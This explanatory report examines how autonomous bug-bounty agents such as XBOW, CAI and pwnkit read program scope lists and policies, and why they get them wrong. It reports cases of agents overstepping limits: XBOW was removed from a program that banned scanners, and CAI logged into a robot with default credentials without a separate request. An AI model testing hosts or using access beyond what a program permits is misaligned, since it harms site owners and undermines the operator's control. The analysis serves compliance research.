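Companies often write such exclusions. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examines the rules of 111 public programs on HackerOne as they stood in January 2016. Among the reasons for excluding an area, it lists third-party hosting first, with blogs, support sites and community forums as typical cases. Shopify, for instance, excluded go.shopify.com and investors.shopify.com because third parties operated them. Other programs excluded their customers' websites, the sites of partners or subsidiaries, or a live site for which they had set up a separate test copy.

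An agent can look up DNS aliases because they are public, but an alias that points to another company's domain doesn't prove that testing is off limits. Many companies run their own code on rented cloud servers and may want that code tested.

*Scope Compliance Auditor* counts a cloud system as in scope if it runs the target's own code or serves the target's own content, and as out of scope if it is a product the target only uses as a customer. It counts the target's settings on a hosted service as in scope, but not the service itself.

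The hosted shop is difficult even under this rule, because the company chose its settings but the hosting service wrote its code. Lennaert Oudshoorn, Intigriti's head of triage, tells Barlow that reports about settings are extremely valuable because the company can correct them itself, whereas it can only report a flaw in the vendor's software to the vendor. The same request to the shop might reveal a problem in the settings or in the code, so the agent can't know in advance which it is testing for.

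IP addresses are a less reliable guide to scope than host names. A hosting service can run hundreds of websites from one address, using the host name in each request to choose the site. If an agent looks up the address of api.example.com and scans that address, it may also scan other companies' sites. *Scope Compliance Auditor* counts the address of an in-scope site's origin server as in scope, which is reasonable for a dedicated machine but not for a shared one.

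A content delivery network (CDN) creates a similar problem. It keeps copies of websites on its own machines near visitors, so a request for api.example.com may reach the CDN before the company's servers. The company presumably wants to hear about flaws in its own software, but the agent's traffic also passes through the CDN's machines.

Even a published address range can be wrong. One of HackerOne's sample IPv6 ranges ends in "/3", which covers one eighth of all possible IPv6 addresses. This is almost certainly a mistake, but a program would parse it without raising an error, although a person would notice it.

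Ownership also changes. If the company buys a competitor, the competitor's websites become its property but don't match `*.example.com`. If it sells a division, an old subdomain may point to the buyer's servers for months.

Domains can also lapse. TIDAL's list includes `*.wimpmusic.com` alongside the tidal.com entries. If TIDAL stopped renewing that domain, anyone could register it, and the scope entry would cover the new owner's hosts until someone removed the entry. Similarly, if the company cancels its hosted shop but forgets to delete the alias, another customer of the hosting service may be able to claim shop.example.com, which security researchers call a subdomain takeover.

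The agent also has to check the address in each redirect before following it. *Scope Compliance Auditor* checks scope by whether the tester will send web requests to a domain, which also avoids blocking legitimate tests that only mention an outside domain. For example, a tester might send api.example.com a request that contains an outside web address, to see how the server handles it, without contacting the outside site directly. A filter that searched the agent's commands for unlisted names would block this test.

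GitHub lets researchers test only sites they know GitHub operates, so a third-party site can be off limits even if it isn't among the 18 exclusions. This condition works well for an agent that fails closed, because the agent can rule out a site simply because it doesn't know who operates it. Under GitHub's rule, the agent would have to skip shop.example.com.

HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* requires researchers who find a flaw in a third-party component to make reasonable efforts to notify the component's owner before reporting the flaw elsewhere, unless the program's policy sets a different rule. If an agent noticed a flaw in the shop software, its operator would normally have to contact the hosting service first. The rule does not permit searching for such flaws, and programs can reject reports about them, as happened in 2025 to some reports from the autonomous tester XBOW.

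### Entries that depend on outside facts

GovTech's entry "Domains where GovTech is the registrar" requires an agent to look up the registrar of each domain it finds. A registrar is a business that registers domain names for their owners.

The lookup identifies a domain's registrar, but the agent needs to know who can authorize testing. Registrars generally don't run their customers' websites and have no authority to let strangers test them. GovTech probably has more authority than a commercial registrar, since its customers are presumably government bodies. Still, the lookup would not show who operates the server behind a name, and the operator might be an outside contractor.

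Some exclusions are just as hard to apply. Among the rules that Laszka and colleagues collected, the website security company Sucuri excluded "any Sucuri customer website". A researcher usually doesn't know who Sucuri's customers are.

Failing closed works better for unclear inclusions than for unclear exclusions. If an agent can't confirm that GovTech is a domain's registrar, it skips that domain. But if it can't tell whether a site belongs to a Sucuri customer, it has to skip every site that might belong to one, or rely on a separate list of sites that Sucuri itself runs.

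### When the list and the policy disagree

According to HackerOne's help page on scope, an asset's instruction appears on both the program page and the report submission form. Plain lists of host names, however, leave out the instruction.

Splitting a scope across several pages can have the same effect. On its internal services page, GitHub lists `*.githubapp.com` as the target and notes that not all subdomains are in scope for rewards, but it lists the exclusions on the main scope page. An agent that read only the services page would know that exceptions exist but not what they are, and should stop testing until it finds them.

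The prose narrows the list in these cases, but it can also extend it. One program page on Intigriti offers up to €50 for an actual subdomain takeover on an out-of-scope asset, as long as the researcher goes no further. Researchers often have to claim the abandoned name themselves to prove a takeover, which here would mean doing so on an asset that the list excludes. The reward suggests that the program accepts this. But Anderson tells researchers on the same platform to report out-of-scope flaws they find by accident and not to knowingly continue testing. He also warns that testing such assets without explicit permission may expose them to legal complaints.

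A person could use Intigriti's "Ask scope question" feature to find out. An unattended agent should test only what both the list and the prose allow, which in this case means giving up a chance at €50.

A rule about which text takes priority would help. When Laszka and colleagues examined HackerOne's platform guidelines, a program's own policy overrode them in any conflict. But that rule doesn't settle conflicts between a program's scope list and its policy. They also criticized HackerOne for telling researchers to review the program's policy before submitting a report, since testing can do harm long before then. HackerOne's current code of conduct requires researchers to review the policy before engaging with a program.

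Intigriti treats hosts that are listed as neither in scope nor out of scope as out of scope. HackerOne lets each organization set preferences for how triagers (the people who first assess reports) handle reports on unlisted assets.

### Exclusions by type of flaw

Most programs also exclude certain types of flaw. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings* is a ready-made list of findings that the platform closes as invalid, except in rare cases with a clear security impact. *Out-of-Scope Bugs*, from the bounty platform HackenProof, excludes forms that let browsers fill in saved text "unless leading to sensitive data leakage".

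An agent can't apply a condition like that before it starts, because it has to test to find out whether data leaks. The exclusion is effectively a rule about which results are worth reporting. If the agent treated it as a ban, it would skip tests that the owner probably wouldn't mind.

Other exclusions ban the testing itself. HackerOne prohibits denial-of-service testing, which can make a system unavailable, unless the program explicitly authorizes it. Laszka and colleagues list denial of service among the flaws for which programs often refuse to pay. The same words in an exclusion list can therefore mean "do not report this", "do not try this" or both.

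GitHub avoids the confusion by stating what researchers may do. They may study denial of service freely on their own copy of its server software. On the live site, they must work in projects or organizations they own and stop as soon as they believe they have affected availability. A program could check who owns a project, but it would need some measure of availability to apply the stopping rule.

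Exclusions with qualifiers require more judgment. *Scope Compliance Auditor* includes an example that excludes clickjacking (tricking someone into clicking a hidden button) on "non-sensitive pages". The prompt treats a login page as sensitive, so testing it for clickjacking is allowed, and an FAQ page as non-sensitive. Those cases are easy, but whether a page of delivery addresses is sensitive depends on what the owner thinks.

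Flaw types may cause more trouble than host names, at least for reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of 1,028 disclosed invalid reports on HackerOne. That analysis found that being out of scope was the leading reason for rejection, and that the type of flaw was the leading characteristic of out-of-scope reports. An agent could match every host name correctly and still have many of its reports rejected.

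### Changes during a test

Suppose the agent downloads the scope at 10 p.m., checks it, and starts testing api.example.com. At 2 a.m., the company's engineers notice the traffic and add api.example.com to the exclusions. The agent's copy of the scope is now outdated.

Organizations generally keep the right to make such changes. In rules quoted by Laszka and colleagues, Yahoo reserved the right to change its program's terms at any time. Anderson advises researchers to check back often because programs also tend to add assets.

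bbscope, a command-line tool that collects scopes from several platforms, can print only the changes since a given time. That would let an agent check for updates cheaply through the night. But by default the tool leaves out-of-scope entries out of its output. A user who kept the default setting would receive `*.example.com` without the exclusion for pay.example.com.

The system behind a name can also change while the scope list stays the same, for example if the company moves api.example.com to an outside service. An agent that runs for hours should therefore fetch the scope and look up the DNS records again at regular intervals, and stop testing any host that no longer passes both checks.

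Even an agent that checks the scope every hour might test api.example.com for 59 minutes after the company excluded it. A safe harbor that covers accidental violations, as GitHub's does, would probably help the researcher then. It would help less if the agent had checked only once, at the start of the night.

### What studies of program rules found

Program rules are fairly short but tend to be hard to read. In the 77 programs whose history Laszka and colleagues could trace, the rules averaged 481 words and ranged from 72 to 1,744. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where 100 is very easy and scores below 30 usually require a college degree, the average was 39.6, and 18 sets of rules scored below 30.

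Programs with rules over 750 words long resolved an average of 189 bugs a year, compared with 49 for those with 250 words or fewer. Programs with 250 to 500 words resolved only 36, so the average did not rise steadily with length.

In a regression on 54 programs, each additional word in the rules was associated with 0.18 more resolved bugs when length was the only variable. After controlling for the program's age, average bounty, website traffic and several specific clauses, the figure fell to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. Rules on duplicate reports and public disclosure were still associated with more resolved bugs. Programs with longer rules may have more systems to test, as the study suggests. The data are more than ten years old and cover only public programs on one platform.

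Elazari (2018) read hundreds of bounty terms and concluded that programs usually disclose their technical scope clearly but often neglect legal authorization. In Laszka and colleagues' sample, only 17 of the 77 programs had a clause about legal action. A scope can be clear enough for a researcher who knows the company and still not settle whether v2.pay.example.com is included, so Elazari's conclusion about technical scope is consistent with the unclear entries above.

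*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* reports that scope was the top factor distinguishing one program from another. For the study, 56 bug hunters listed what mattered to them, 159 rated the resulting 54 factors, and 24 gave interviews. The most serious challenge was communication problems, including slow responses and disputes. The disputes it describes are mostly about how programs grade reports and what they pay, so the study doesn't show how often people disagree about whether an asset is in scope.

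Zheng and colleagues tested whether a scope list helps a language model judge reports. They collected 9,942 disclosed HackerOne reports, including 1,400 that programs had rejected, and asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to classify them as valid or invalid. It recognized only about a third of the invalid ones. In some of the errors, the report described a plausible flaw, but the model couldn't have known from the report alone that the asset was out of scope.

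Giving GPT-5 the program's scope list for one category of report, information disclosure, lowered its accuracy from 78.1 to 69.9 percent. The model caught slightly more of the invalid reports, 33.3 percent instead of 29.3, but also rejected many more valid ones. Giving it examples of past decisions with reasons for the rejections instead raised accuracy to 88.5 percent. Adding the scope list to those examples lowered accuracy to 80.3 percent.

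Zheng and colleagues think the lists were too general to help. The lists may also have been less useful because the model received only each asset's name, type and in-or-out status, without the program's other asset details. The scope pages may also have been newer than the reports. In the part of Palo Alto Software's list that the study reproduces, www.outpost.co is out of scope. The study also describes a bug reported in app.outpost.co, which the same program fixed and for which it rewarded the reporter. The program may have changed its scope between the report and the list, or it may have always treated the two hosts differently.

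The model had to predict whether a program would accept a report, which depends on whether the flaw is real and serious as well as on scope. An agent deciding whether to send a request to app.outpost.co only has to determine whether the scope permits it, but must do so before anyone has reviewed a report.

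## 2025: the first autonomous testers read program rules

In June 2025 a testing agent called XBOW became the first autonomous tester to top HackerOne's US ranking. To get there, the startup behind it, also called XBOW, had to work out what a large number of programs would let an agent do. The startup used software to read most of the program rules and had people read the rest.

### XBOW's campaign on HackerOne

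The company first tried its agent on security puzzles and then on open-source applications, whose source code it could read. On HackerOne, the agent worked from outside, as other researchers do. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins quotes an early progress report in which the company said it had submitted 65 reports since September 2024, including 20 critical findings, and ranked 11th in the United States.

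In the same February 2025 post, HackerOne set its first rules for hackbots. An agent had to follow each program's policy, and its operator was responsible for making sure it did. A human expert also had to investigate and confirm every potential flaw before submission. HackerOne added that hackbots must not operate fully autonomously "yet". The human check it described can stop a bad report, but it happens after the agent has sent its requests, so it can't prevent a test on an excluded host.

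In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW says it began by collecting program scopes and policies, which were not always machine-readable, and parsed them with language models and "some manual curation". It admits to "a few hiccups", including one in which a program that did not allow "automatic scanners" officially removed XBOW.

HackerOne's scope records have no field for automated testing, so the ban was almost certainly in the program's prose. XBOW doesn't explain what went wrong. Its software may have missed the ban, or someone may have thought "automatic scanners" meant older tools that run a fixed list of checks. A human researcher could make the second mistake just as easily.

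In August, XBOW's head of security, Nico Waisman (2025), announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the agent had ranked first globally for the second quarter. He said the company would stop chasing the leaderboard and concentrate on testing customers' software before release, but would still try out experimental features on HackerOne. A customer who orders a pre-release test can set its scope directly, so nobody has to infer permission from a public policy.

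### What happened to the reports

XBOW says it submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities. The outcomes it lists add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged | 303 | Acknowledged but not resolved, mostly by unpaid programs |
| Informative | 209 | Useful information that needs no security action |
| Duplicate | 208 | Already reported |
| Resolved | 130 | The program fixed the flaw |
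| Pending | 125 | Waiting for the program's review |
| Not applicable | 36 | Mostly closed by XBOW's own team |
| New | 33 | Not yet assessed |

The company also claims that program owners confirmed every submission as a real flaw, which is inconsistent with these numbers. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a much lower count, 285 vulnerabilities, perhaps because it covers a different period.

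Scope errors are most likely to be among the informative reports, which make up a fifth of the total. XBOW doesn't give a number, but says many of these reports came from programs with specific exclusions, such as flaws in third-party software or cache poisoning (getting a cache to store a harmful page and serve it to other visitors).

Programs also close reports as informative for reasons unrelated to scope. Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons programs reject information-disclosure reports. Of the 12 kinds of informative report they found, only two clearly concern scope or third parties, and most of the others cover harmless or intended behavior. In one of their cases, a researcher correctly reported that airship.paragonie.com revealed a file path, but the program closed the report as informative because the asset was out of scope.

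This kind of mistake has very little effect on a researcher's reputation score, which determines rank on HackerOne's US leaderboard. On the scale that Zheng and colleagues give, a resolved report earns seven points, an informative one earns nothing, and one marked not applicable loses five. XBOW could therefore lead the ranking even if many of its 209 informative reports came from misreading exclusions.

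The figures can't show how often the agent made scope errors, because they count only reports. If the agent tested an excluded host and found nothing, it had nothing to submit. XBOW's staff could also drop out-of-scope findings during their review. But a report about an excluded type of flaw doesn't prove that the agent ran a forbidden test, since some exclusions apply only to reporting.

### From program page to submitted report

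XBOW's account is detailed enough to reconstruct most of the process. The table lists a possible error for each step, although XBOW has acknowledged problems only with reading the rules.

| Step | Possible error | Human role at XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the scope list and prose | One of them is missing or out of date | None described |
| 2. Extract the rules | A ban or condition gets lost | Some manual curation |
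| 3. Expand wildcards into hosts | The result includes excluded or third-party hosts | None described |
| 4. Rank the targets | The agent contacts hosts before checking them against the rules | Staff chose where to point the agent |
| 5. Test | A redirect leads out of scope, or requests come too fast | None described after the start |
| 6. Check the finding | A real flaw passes although the test was not allowed | None described; validation was automated |
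| 7. Submit | The report concerns an excluded asset or type of flaw | The security team reviewed findings |

The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of pwnkit, another autonomous tester, found unusable scope lists in 23 of 292 paid programs. Seventeen lists were empty, and six contained only assets of type "Other". These programs had put their scope in the policy text instead. An agent that relies on the list will skip them, which is safe but loses possible bounties. The maker expects tools that take scope from the policy text to break the rules, but this seems too pessimistic, since human researchers have to read the same text.

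If software misses a ban while extracting rules from a policy, the error is hard to notice later. For example, if it fails to record "Do not fuzz the checkout", the program's database entry looks the same as if the policy had never included that rule. Keeping the original policy text next to the extracted rules would at least let a reviewer compare them.

XBOW says only that it used "a bit of 'magic'" to find subdomains. A wildcard can match a host that another company runs, as the cases in the previous section show, so each new subdomain needs its own check.

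XBOW ranked targets by scoring signals such as their appearance, firewalls, HTTP status codes, redirects, login forms and the number of reachable endpoints. Collecting most of these signals means sending requests to the host. If a program excludes pay.example.com but the agent doesn't apply exclusions until just before the main test, the agent will already have visited the site to score it. That visit might also break the rules of a program that bans automatic scanners.

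XBOW also grouped similar sites so that it didn't have to test every copy. It compared page content with SimHash, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints, and also compared screenshots. The company notes that a flaw in one copy often exists in the others. But a program may allow tests on its staging copy and exclude the live site. In that case, an agent that tests the live site to confirm the same flaw is out of scope.

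XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that staff started a test by giving the agent a web address and sometimes login details, and after that "off it goes". Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, called the agent "autonomous within the scope you set for it". So the part of XBOW that attacked websites probably never interpreted a policy. Separate software and staff had done that beforehand, and any mistakes they made carried over into the agent's testing.

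XBOW built "validators" to confirm that a flaw was real. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a hostile script in a visitor's browser, an automated browser visited the page to see whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on XBOW and teaches at NYU, warned against trusting a language model's report of a flaw and recommended checks without AI. De Moor put the rate of false findings between zero and 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw. But confirming that a script ran on pay.example.com doesn't show whether the test was allowed, and the validator has to visit the site again to confirm it.

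XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy. XBOW describes its agent as needing "no human input". That is fair for the testing itself, but people helped interpret the rules at the start and decided which findings to submit at the end.

### How other agents receive their scope

Many tools rely on their user to read the program's rules. The Spanish company Alias Robotics released CAI, an open-source framework for building security agents. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) shows users naming the target in a typed instruction, such as a request for a penetration test on a particular IP address. The user can interrupt the agent at any time, but if the user forgets to pass on a rule from the program's policy, the agent has no way to take it into account.

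In one demonstration, a user asked CAI to scan a local network and find robots with web servers. The agent found one and logged in with the factory username and password, both "admin". The published excerpts show no separate request to log in. Such a login may be fine on a company's own robot, but a bounty program might allow the scan and forbid guessing passwords.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried CAI on public bounty programs. In one week, people without a security background reported six flaws and three professional hunters reported four. Bugcrowd rejected one of the professionals' reports, about a mobile app, as out of scope, and the other three were still awaiting triage. It is unclear whether the hunter or the agent misjudged the scope. The professionals also complained that CAI checked only some of the domains they gave it before moving on to exploiting flaws.

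Other agents fetch scopes through connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. Glama's *Best HackerOne MCP Servers*, a directory page, lists nine. Two can check whether a given host is in scope, and one of these returns exclusions "as caveats", so an agent has to check the caveats even when the host matches. A third is advertised as submitting reports automatically, which leaves no obvious place for the human check that HackerOne required in 2025.

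Glama's *get_program_scope* describes one connector's tool as returning a program's "in-scope assets", but the tool's code passes on every record it receives, including those marked as not eligible for submission. An agent that trusted the description would mistake excluded assets for targets unless it checked the eligibility field in each record.

The same tool accepts a page size of up to 100 records and has no setting to request the next page. For a program with 150 entries, the agent would probably miss 50, some of which could be exclusions. The tool also returns the date HackerOne created each record but not the date of its last change. Its description recommends it for choosing the right asset when drafting a report, where these gaps matter less than they would before a test.

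Another connector listed by Glama has one tool that fetches a program's full policy, including its prose rules, and another that summarizes its scope list. An agent that called only the second tool would probably never see a rule that applied to the whole program.

Some agents keep the scope in an internal file. *SPECA* (2026) describes a system that audits several programs written to the same specification. Its developers used the system in a security contest covering 11 Ethereum clients (programs that run the Ethereum blockchain). The system needs a scope file called `BUG_BOUNTY_SCOPE.json`. The example in its documentation includes folders such as `src/consensus/`, excludes folders such as `tests/` and `vendor/`, and defines four severity levels.

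SPECA first uses the file to label the properties it plans to check as in or out of scope. It then applies the file's severity levels, and during the final review it checks whether each suspected flaw is in the included code. If the file is missing, the run stops, so SPECA fails closed in at least this respect.

But someone has to write the file, and the example has no field for the address of the official rules or for an expiry date. SPECA would accept an outdated or mistaken file without a warning. The documentation also shows a version for comparing several programs that replaces folders with descriptions such as "Polynomial operations". Software can check whether a file is in a given folder, but deciding which code counts as a polynomial operation takes interpretation. Errors are less serious here than on a live website, because reading source code doesn't send requests to anyone's servers.

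pwnkit compares every web address in a report with the program's scope list and holds the report if an address isn't in scope. This check, too, comes after testing. An earlier version of its filter accepted the address `::1` and rejected `127.0.0.1`, although both refer to the machine the software is running on. The two addresses are written in different formats, and pwnkit now converts them to a common form before checking.

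### The missing accuracy figures

No published study appears to measure how accurately language models extract scope and testing rules from program policies. XBOW did not publish an error rate for its parsing.

Research on related tasks doesn't test whether agents can work out what a program permits. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether agents can find, exploit or patch flaws, using 25 open-source systems and 40 flaws that earned bounties. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines how language models misjudge the severity of flaws in bounty reports. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closest, but they gave GPT-5 a list that already marked each asset as in or out of scope, so the model didn't have to extract the scope itself.

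A useful study would compare a model's answers with program owners' answers about whether specific activities were allowed on specific hosts. It should count wrong permissions separately from wrong refusals. If owners allowed 900 out of 1,000 proposed tests, software that always answered yes would be 90 percent accurate even though it approved all 100 forbidden tests.

The data from Zheng and colleagues show the same problem. About 86 percent of their reports were valid, so accepting every report would have been more accurate than GPT-5, which was right 82 percent of the time on their test set. Models have improved a great deal since 2025 and may now extract rules well, but an operator who wants to know the error rate has to measure it.

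### HackerOne's advice to rephrase the bans

In mid-2025, HackerOne's Michiel Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that programs should check whether their policies allowed hackbots and consider rephrasing any restriction on "automated testing". He advised them to judge a finding by its quality instead of how someone found it, and to hold AI agents to the same standard as humans. He also recommended HackerOne's own tool for filtering out false reports. HackerOne sells services to these programs, so it had a commercial interest in the advice, but the wording of many bans does predate testing agents.

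Some programs were already frustrated by AI-generated reports. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced an announcement from curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Curl would require everyone who reported a flaw through HackerOne to say whether they had used AI, and would immediately ban anyone who sent "AI slop". The project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. According to pwnkit, curl later announced that it was ending its paid program because of the volume of AI-generated reports.

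curl's complaint is compatible with Prins's principle, since it concerns the quality of the reports. The difficulty is that someone has to assess that quality, and a small project may not have the time. GitHub's *Raising the bar* puts the burden on researchers. GitHub welcomes AI tools, but it wants researchers to verify and reproduce a finding before they submit it, and it holds the human researcher accountable for accuracy.

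Judging findings by quality doesn't limit the side effects of testing. An organization may ban scanners because its servers are fragile or because heavy traffic sets off alarms. Excellent reports solve neither problem, and many tests find nothing and so produce no report to judge. Prins's advice makes sense for programs that banned scanners to keep out bad reports. Other programs would do better to replace the ban with a rate limit or a list of fragile systems.

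Researchers also objected that a funded company shouldn't compete with individuals on the same leaderboard. Prins largely accepted this, telling CyberScoop that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. Although HackerOne was asking programs to treat agents like humans, its *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced separate rankings for individuals and for groups, including AI-powered ones.

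Some people also doubted the value of the agents' findings. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, told CyberScoop that XBOW's finds were mostly "surface material", and Prins said that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. De Moor disagreed. By XBOW's count, programs had rated about a third of the vulnerabilities it submitted over 90 days as high or critical, which suggests that its finds were not all trivial.

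If a program follows HackerOne's advice by replacing its ban on automated testing with a sentence that allows it at up to two requests per second, an agent that fails closed can test within that limit. If the program only deletes the ban, its policy no longer mentions automation, and the agent still has no permission to test.

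## 2026: which programs allow automated testing

Suppose the invented shop adds "Do not use automated scanners" to its policy on HackerOne but leaves its scope list unchanged. The record for shop.example.com still has `eligible_for_submission` set to true, and a researcher may still test the site by hand. A testing agent that reads only the list will not see that the shop has barred it. In 2025, XBOW lost its place in one program because of a ban of this kind.

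An agent's operator also has to follow the platform's rules. HackerOne, Intigriti and Bugcrowd all have rules on AI use, but these cover reports in much more detail than they cover testing.

### HackerOne's rules for agents

HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) require everyone who tests through the platform to follow its Code of Conduct. The current Code encourages members to use AI for reconnaissance and finding flaws, but they must stay within each program's scope and respect its limits on automation, request volume and request rate. An operator whose agent ignores the shop's new sentence therefore breaks the platform's rules as well as the shop's.

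The Code repeats, almost word for word, the hackbot principles that Prins announced in February 2025, including compliance with program policies and a human check before submission. The main change is the removal of the word "yet" from the ban on operating fully autonomously. HackerOne may have become more cautious, or the change may only be stylistic.

It is unclear whether the ban on full autonomy covers testing or only reporting. Suppose a researcher runs an agent overnight on a program that allows automation, then checks the findings in the morning before submitting them. The agent "operated" unsupervised, which sounds like full autonomy. But the only human task the Code describes under this rule is to "investigate, validate, and confirm" potential flaws before submission, and the researcher did that.

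Two other things suggest the rule covers only reporting. In its section on testing, HackerOne lists "autonomous or semi-autonomous agents" among the AI tools that members are accountable for, which would be odd if members could not use autonomous agents. HackerOne also ranked XBOW first in the United States in 2025 under almost the same rule, although nobody seems to have supervised XBOW's agent once a test started.

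But HackerOne requires members to review and validate "all AI-generated outputs". If an agent's requests count as outputs, someone would have to approve each one before the agent sends it. HackerOne more likely meant reports, because members must check the outputs for accuracy and completeness, which makes little sense for a single web request. So the platform probably allows unattended testing if a person checks the results, but an operator can't be certain, and any program can set a stricter rule.

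The Code has separate penalties for bad reports and for bad testing:

| Offense | Large-scale low-quality or unverified reports, including misuse of AI | Service degradation or unsafe testing |
|---|---|---|
| First | Final warning | "Educational" |
| Second | 12-month ban | First warning |
| Third | Permanent ban | Second warning |
| Fourth | | Final warning |
| Fifth | | 12-month ban |
| Sixth | | Permanent ban |

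HackerOne counts research that violates a program's policies as unsafe testing, so the operator of an agent that scanned the shop despite its ban would probably start at the mildest enforcement step. Someone who sent hundreds of unchecked reports about a site open to agents would start with a final warning. Bad reports take up the time of HackerOne and its customers, which may explain the difference, but an unwanted scan can do more damage than an unwanted report.

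HackerOne describes these steps as a minimum and can skip some of them for a serious offense. A program can also impose its own sanctions.

### Commercial accounts

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), effective 11 May, apply to members who act in a "commercial capacity". These are companies and other legal entities, anyone using the platform on behalf of one, and anyone who receives money from a third party beyond ordinary bounties. Individuals who team up, or who set up a company only to collect their own bounties, are not commercial members.

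None of these criteria concerns automation. An employee who tests by hand for a security firm is a commercial member, but a hobbyist who runs fifty agents is not. Only the firm's profile carries a "Business" label, so the shop can't tell from the label which of them used software. According to HackerOne's help page *Researcher Business Accounts*, the label helps make "AI-enabled or organization-backed participation more visible", but HackerOne has no separate registration for AI agents.

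Commercial members must identify themselves as commercial and name one to three account owners, who verify their identity every year and are responsible for everything that happens through the account. HackerOne therefore has a verified person to contact if a firm's agent causes trouble. A firm that works for a client must tell HackerOne, and also the program if the program's policy requires it.

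The terms also forbid commercial members to copy, extract or analyze data from the platform unless HackerOne or the program's policy expressly permits it. A literal reading could cover how XBOW collected and parsed program rules. HackerOne presumably doesn't mind an agent reading the rules of a program it is about to test, since HackerOne provides an API for fetching scope lists and nobody can follow a policy without analyzing it. A company building a database of every program's rules should probably ask first.

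### Private scopes on hosted models

Some HackerOne programs are private, so only invited researchers can see them. A private program's name, scope and bounty amounts are confidential under the Code. Members may disclose them only to HackerOne's employees and to other members of the program.

This causes difficulties for an agent that runs on a hosted model, meaning a language model on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The agent sends that company everything it gives the model to read.

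An explicit rule bars commercial members from entering confidential or other non-public information from the platform into third-party AI tools unless HackerOne or the customer expressly permits it. The rule covers a private program's scope and any login details the program gives researchers through the platform.

The program's policy may contain the necessary permission, but the agent can't send the policy to its model to check. A person has to read it first, or the operator needs software that can read it without sending the text elsewhere.

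Individual members have no equivalent rule about AI tools, but HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024) forbid all members from divulging confidential information to a third party. The Code also forbids disclosing a private program to anyone outside HackerOne and the program, and a model provider is outside both. An individual with a private invitation should therefore ask for permission too, even though one could argue that sending text to a model doesn't divulge it, especially if the provider deletes it soon afterwards and no employee reads it.

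Public programs are simpler because their scopes are not confidential, but it is unclear whether members may put an agent's findings into third-party AI tools. The commercial terms list "vulnerability details" among the things members must keep out of these tools. This may refer only to details from the platform, such as earlier reports. But the ban also covers customers' confidential information, which the general terms define broadly enough to include technical information about a customer in connection with its program.

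On the broader reading, a company's agent would break the terms as soon as a reply from shop.example.com revealed a flaw, because the agent would pass the reply to its hosted model. HackerOne is very unlikely to have intended this, since it encourages members to find flaws with AI. Still, a company that relies on a hosted model would want HackerOne to confirm that it didn't.

An operator can avoid most of the problem by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Read literally, the phrase "third-party AI tools" might include a model that another company trained, but no information would leave the operator's control. Withholding only the scope list from a hosted model helps less. Ordinary software could check each host against the private list, but the model would still need the name of the host it was testing, and that name could identify the program.

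Other organizations have rules that could affect hosted models even in public programs. Intigriti's *Community Code of Conduct* forbids unapproved third-party testing tools that process personal information or details for reproducing a flaw. Its example is XSS Hunter, a tool for finding cross-site scripting, but an agent on a hosted model handles the same kind of details. JPMorgan Chase's *Rules of Engagement* forbid researchers to upload vulnerability content to "third-party utilities" such as GitHub, Dropbox and YouTube. The bank was probably worried about people publishing or sharing files, but a hosted model also fits the description.

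### pwnkit's audit of 590 programs

The only large count of automation rules comes from pwnkit's maker, whose audit also supplied the previous section's figures on empty scope lists. On 6 May 2026, the maker used HackerOne's API to fetch the records of all 590 programs visible to one logged-in researcher account. Software then searched the policies for words such as "automated", "scanner", "tool" and "fuzz", together with nearby words such as "prohibited" or "encouraged", and sorted the programs into four groups.

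| Group | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bans automation, scanners or fuzzing | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discourages or limits automation | 198 | 33.6% |
| Makes no statement | 259 | 43.9% |
| Explicitly allows automation, with a rate limit | 2 | 0.3% |

Only 455 of these programs were accepting reports. Of those, 231 paid bounties, and 172 of the 231 did not ban automation. An agent that relies on scope lists would also have to skip 23 of the 292 paid programs, because those 23 had no usable entries.

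The audit also gave each program a score from 0 to 100 and described the 21 programs that scored 80 or more as "AI-tool-ready by policy". This is misleading, because only one of the 21 explicitly allowed automation. The automation rule was one of six components of the score, which also included whether the program paid, whether it was open and how many of its assets were websites. The score therefore measures how well a program suits pwnkit rather than whether it permits AI agents.

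Of the 21 top programs, 20 had adopted HackerOne's standard safe harbor, which the maker called the strongest single predictor of readiness. But adopting the safe harbor was one of the six components of the score, so part of the connection comes from how the maker calculated it.

The four groups can also misrepresent a policy. The second group, programs that discourage automation, includes policies with rate-limit language, so the shop's speed limit could have put it there even before it banned scanners. Its rule against fuzzing the checkout could even have put it among the bans, although the rule was meant to protect only one page. The maker hasn't published the exact search patterns, so it's impossible to tell which group the shop would have ended up in.

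A keyword search can also mistake a rule about reporting for a rule about testing. A program that rejects "reports from automated scanners" may only want to avoid raw scanner output, and may still allow researchers to run a scanner and check the results. The search can also miss a ban such as "manual testing only", which rules out agents completely but contains none of the four words that the maker gives as examples.

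The audit's maker doesn't report checking the classification, for example by having a person read 50 of the policies and compare the results. Nobody else can check it against the original data because they are private. Another researcher could fetch the records again, but might see different programs because of different invitations. The maker calls the 590 programs "public", although a logged-in account may also see private ones.

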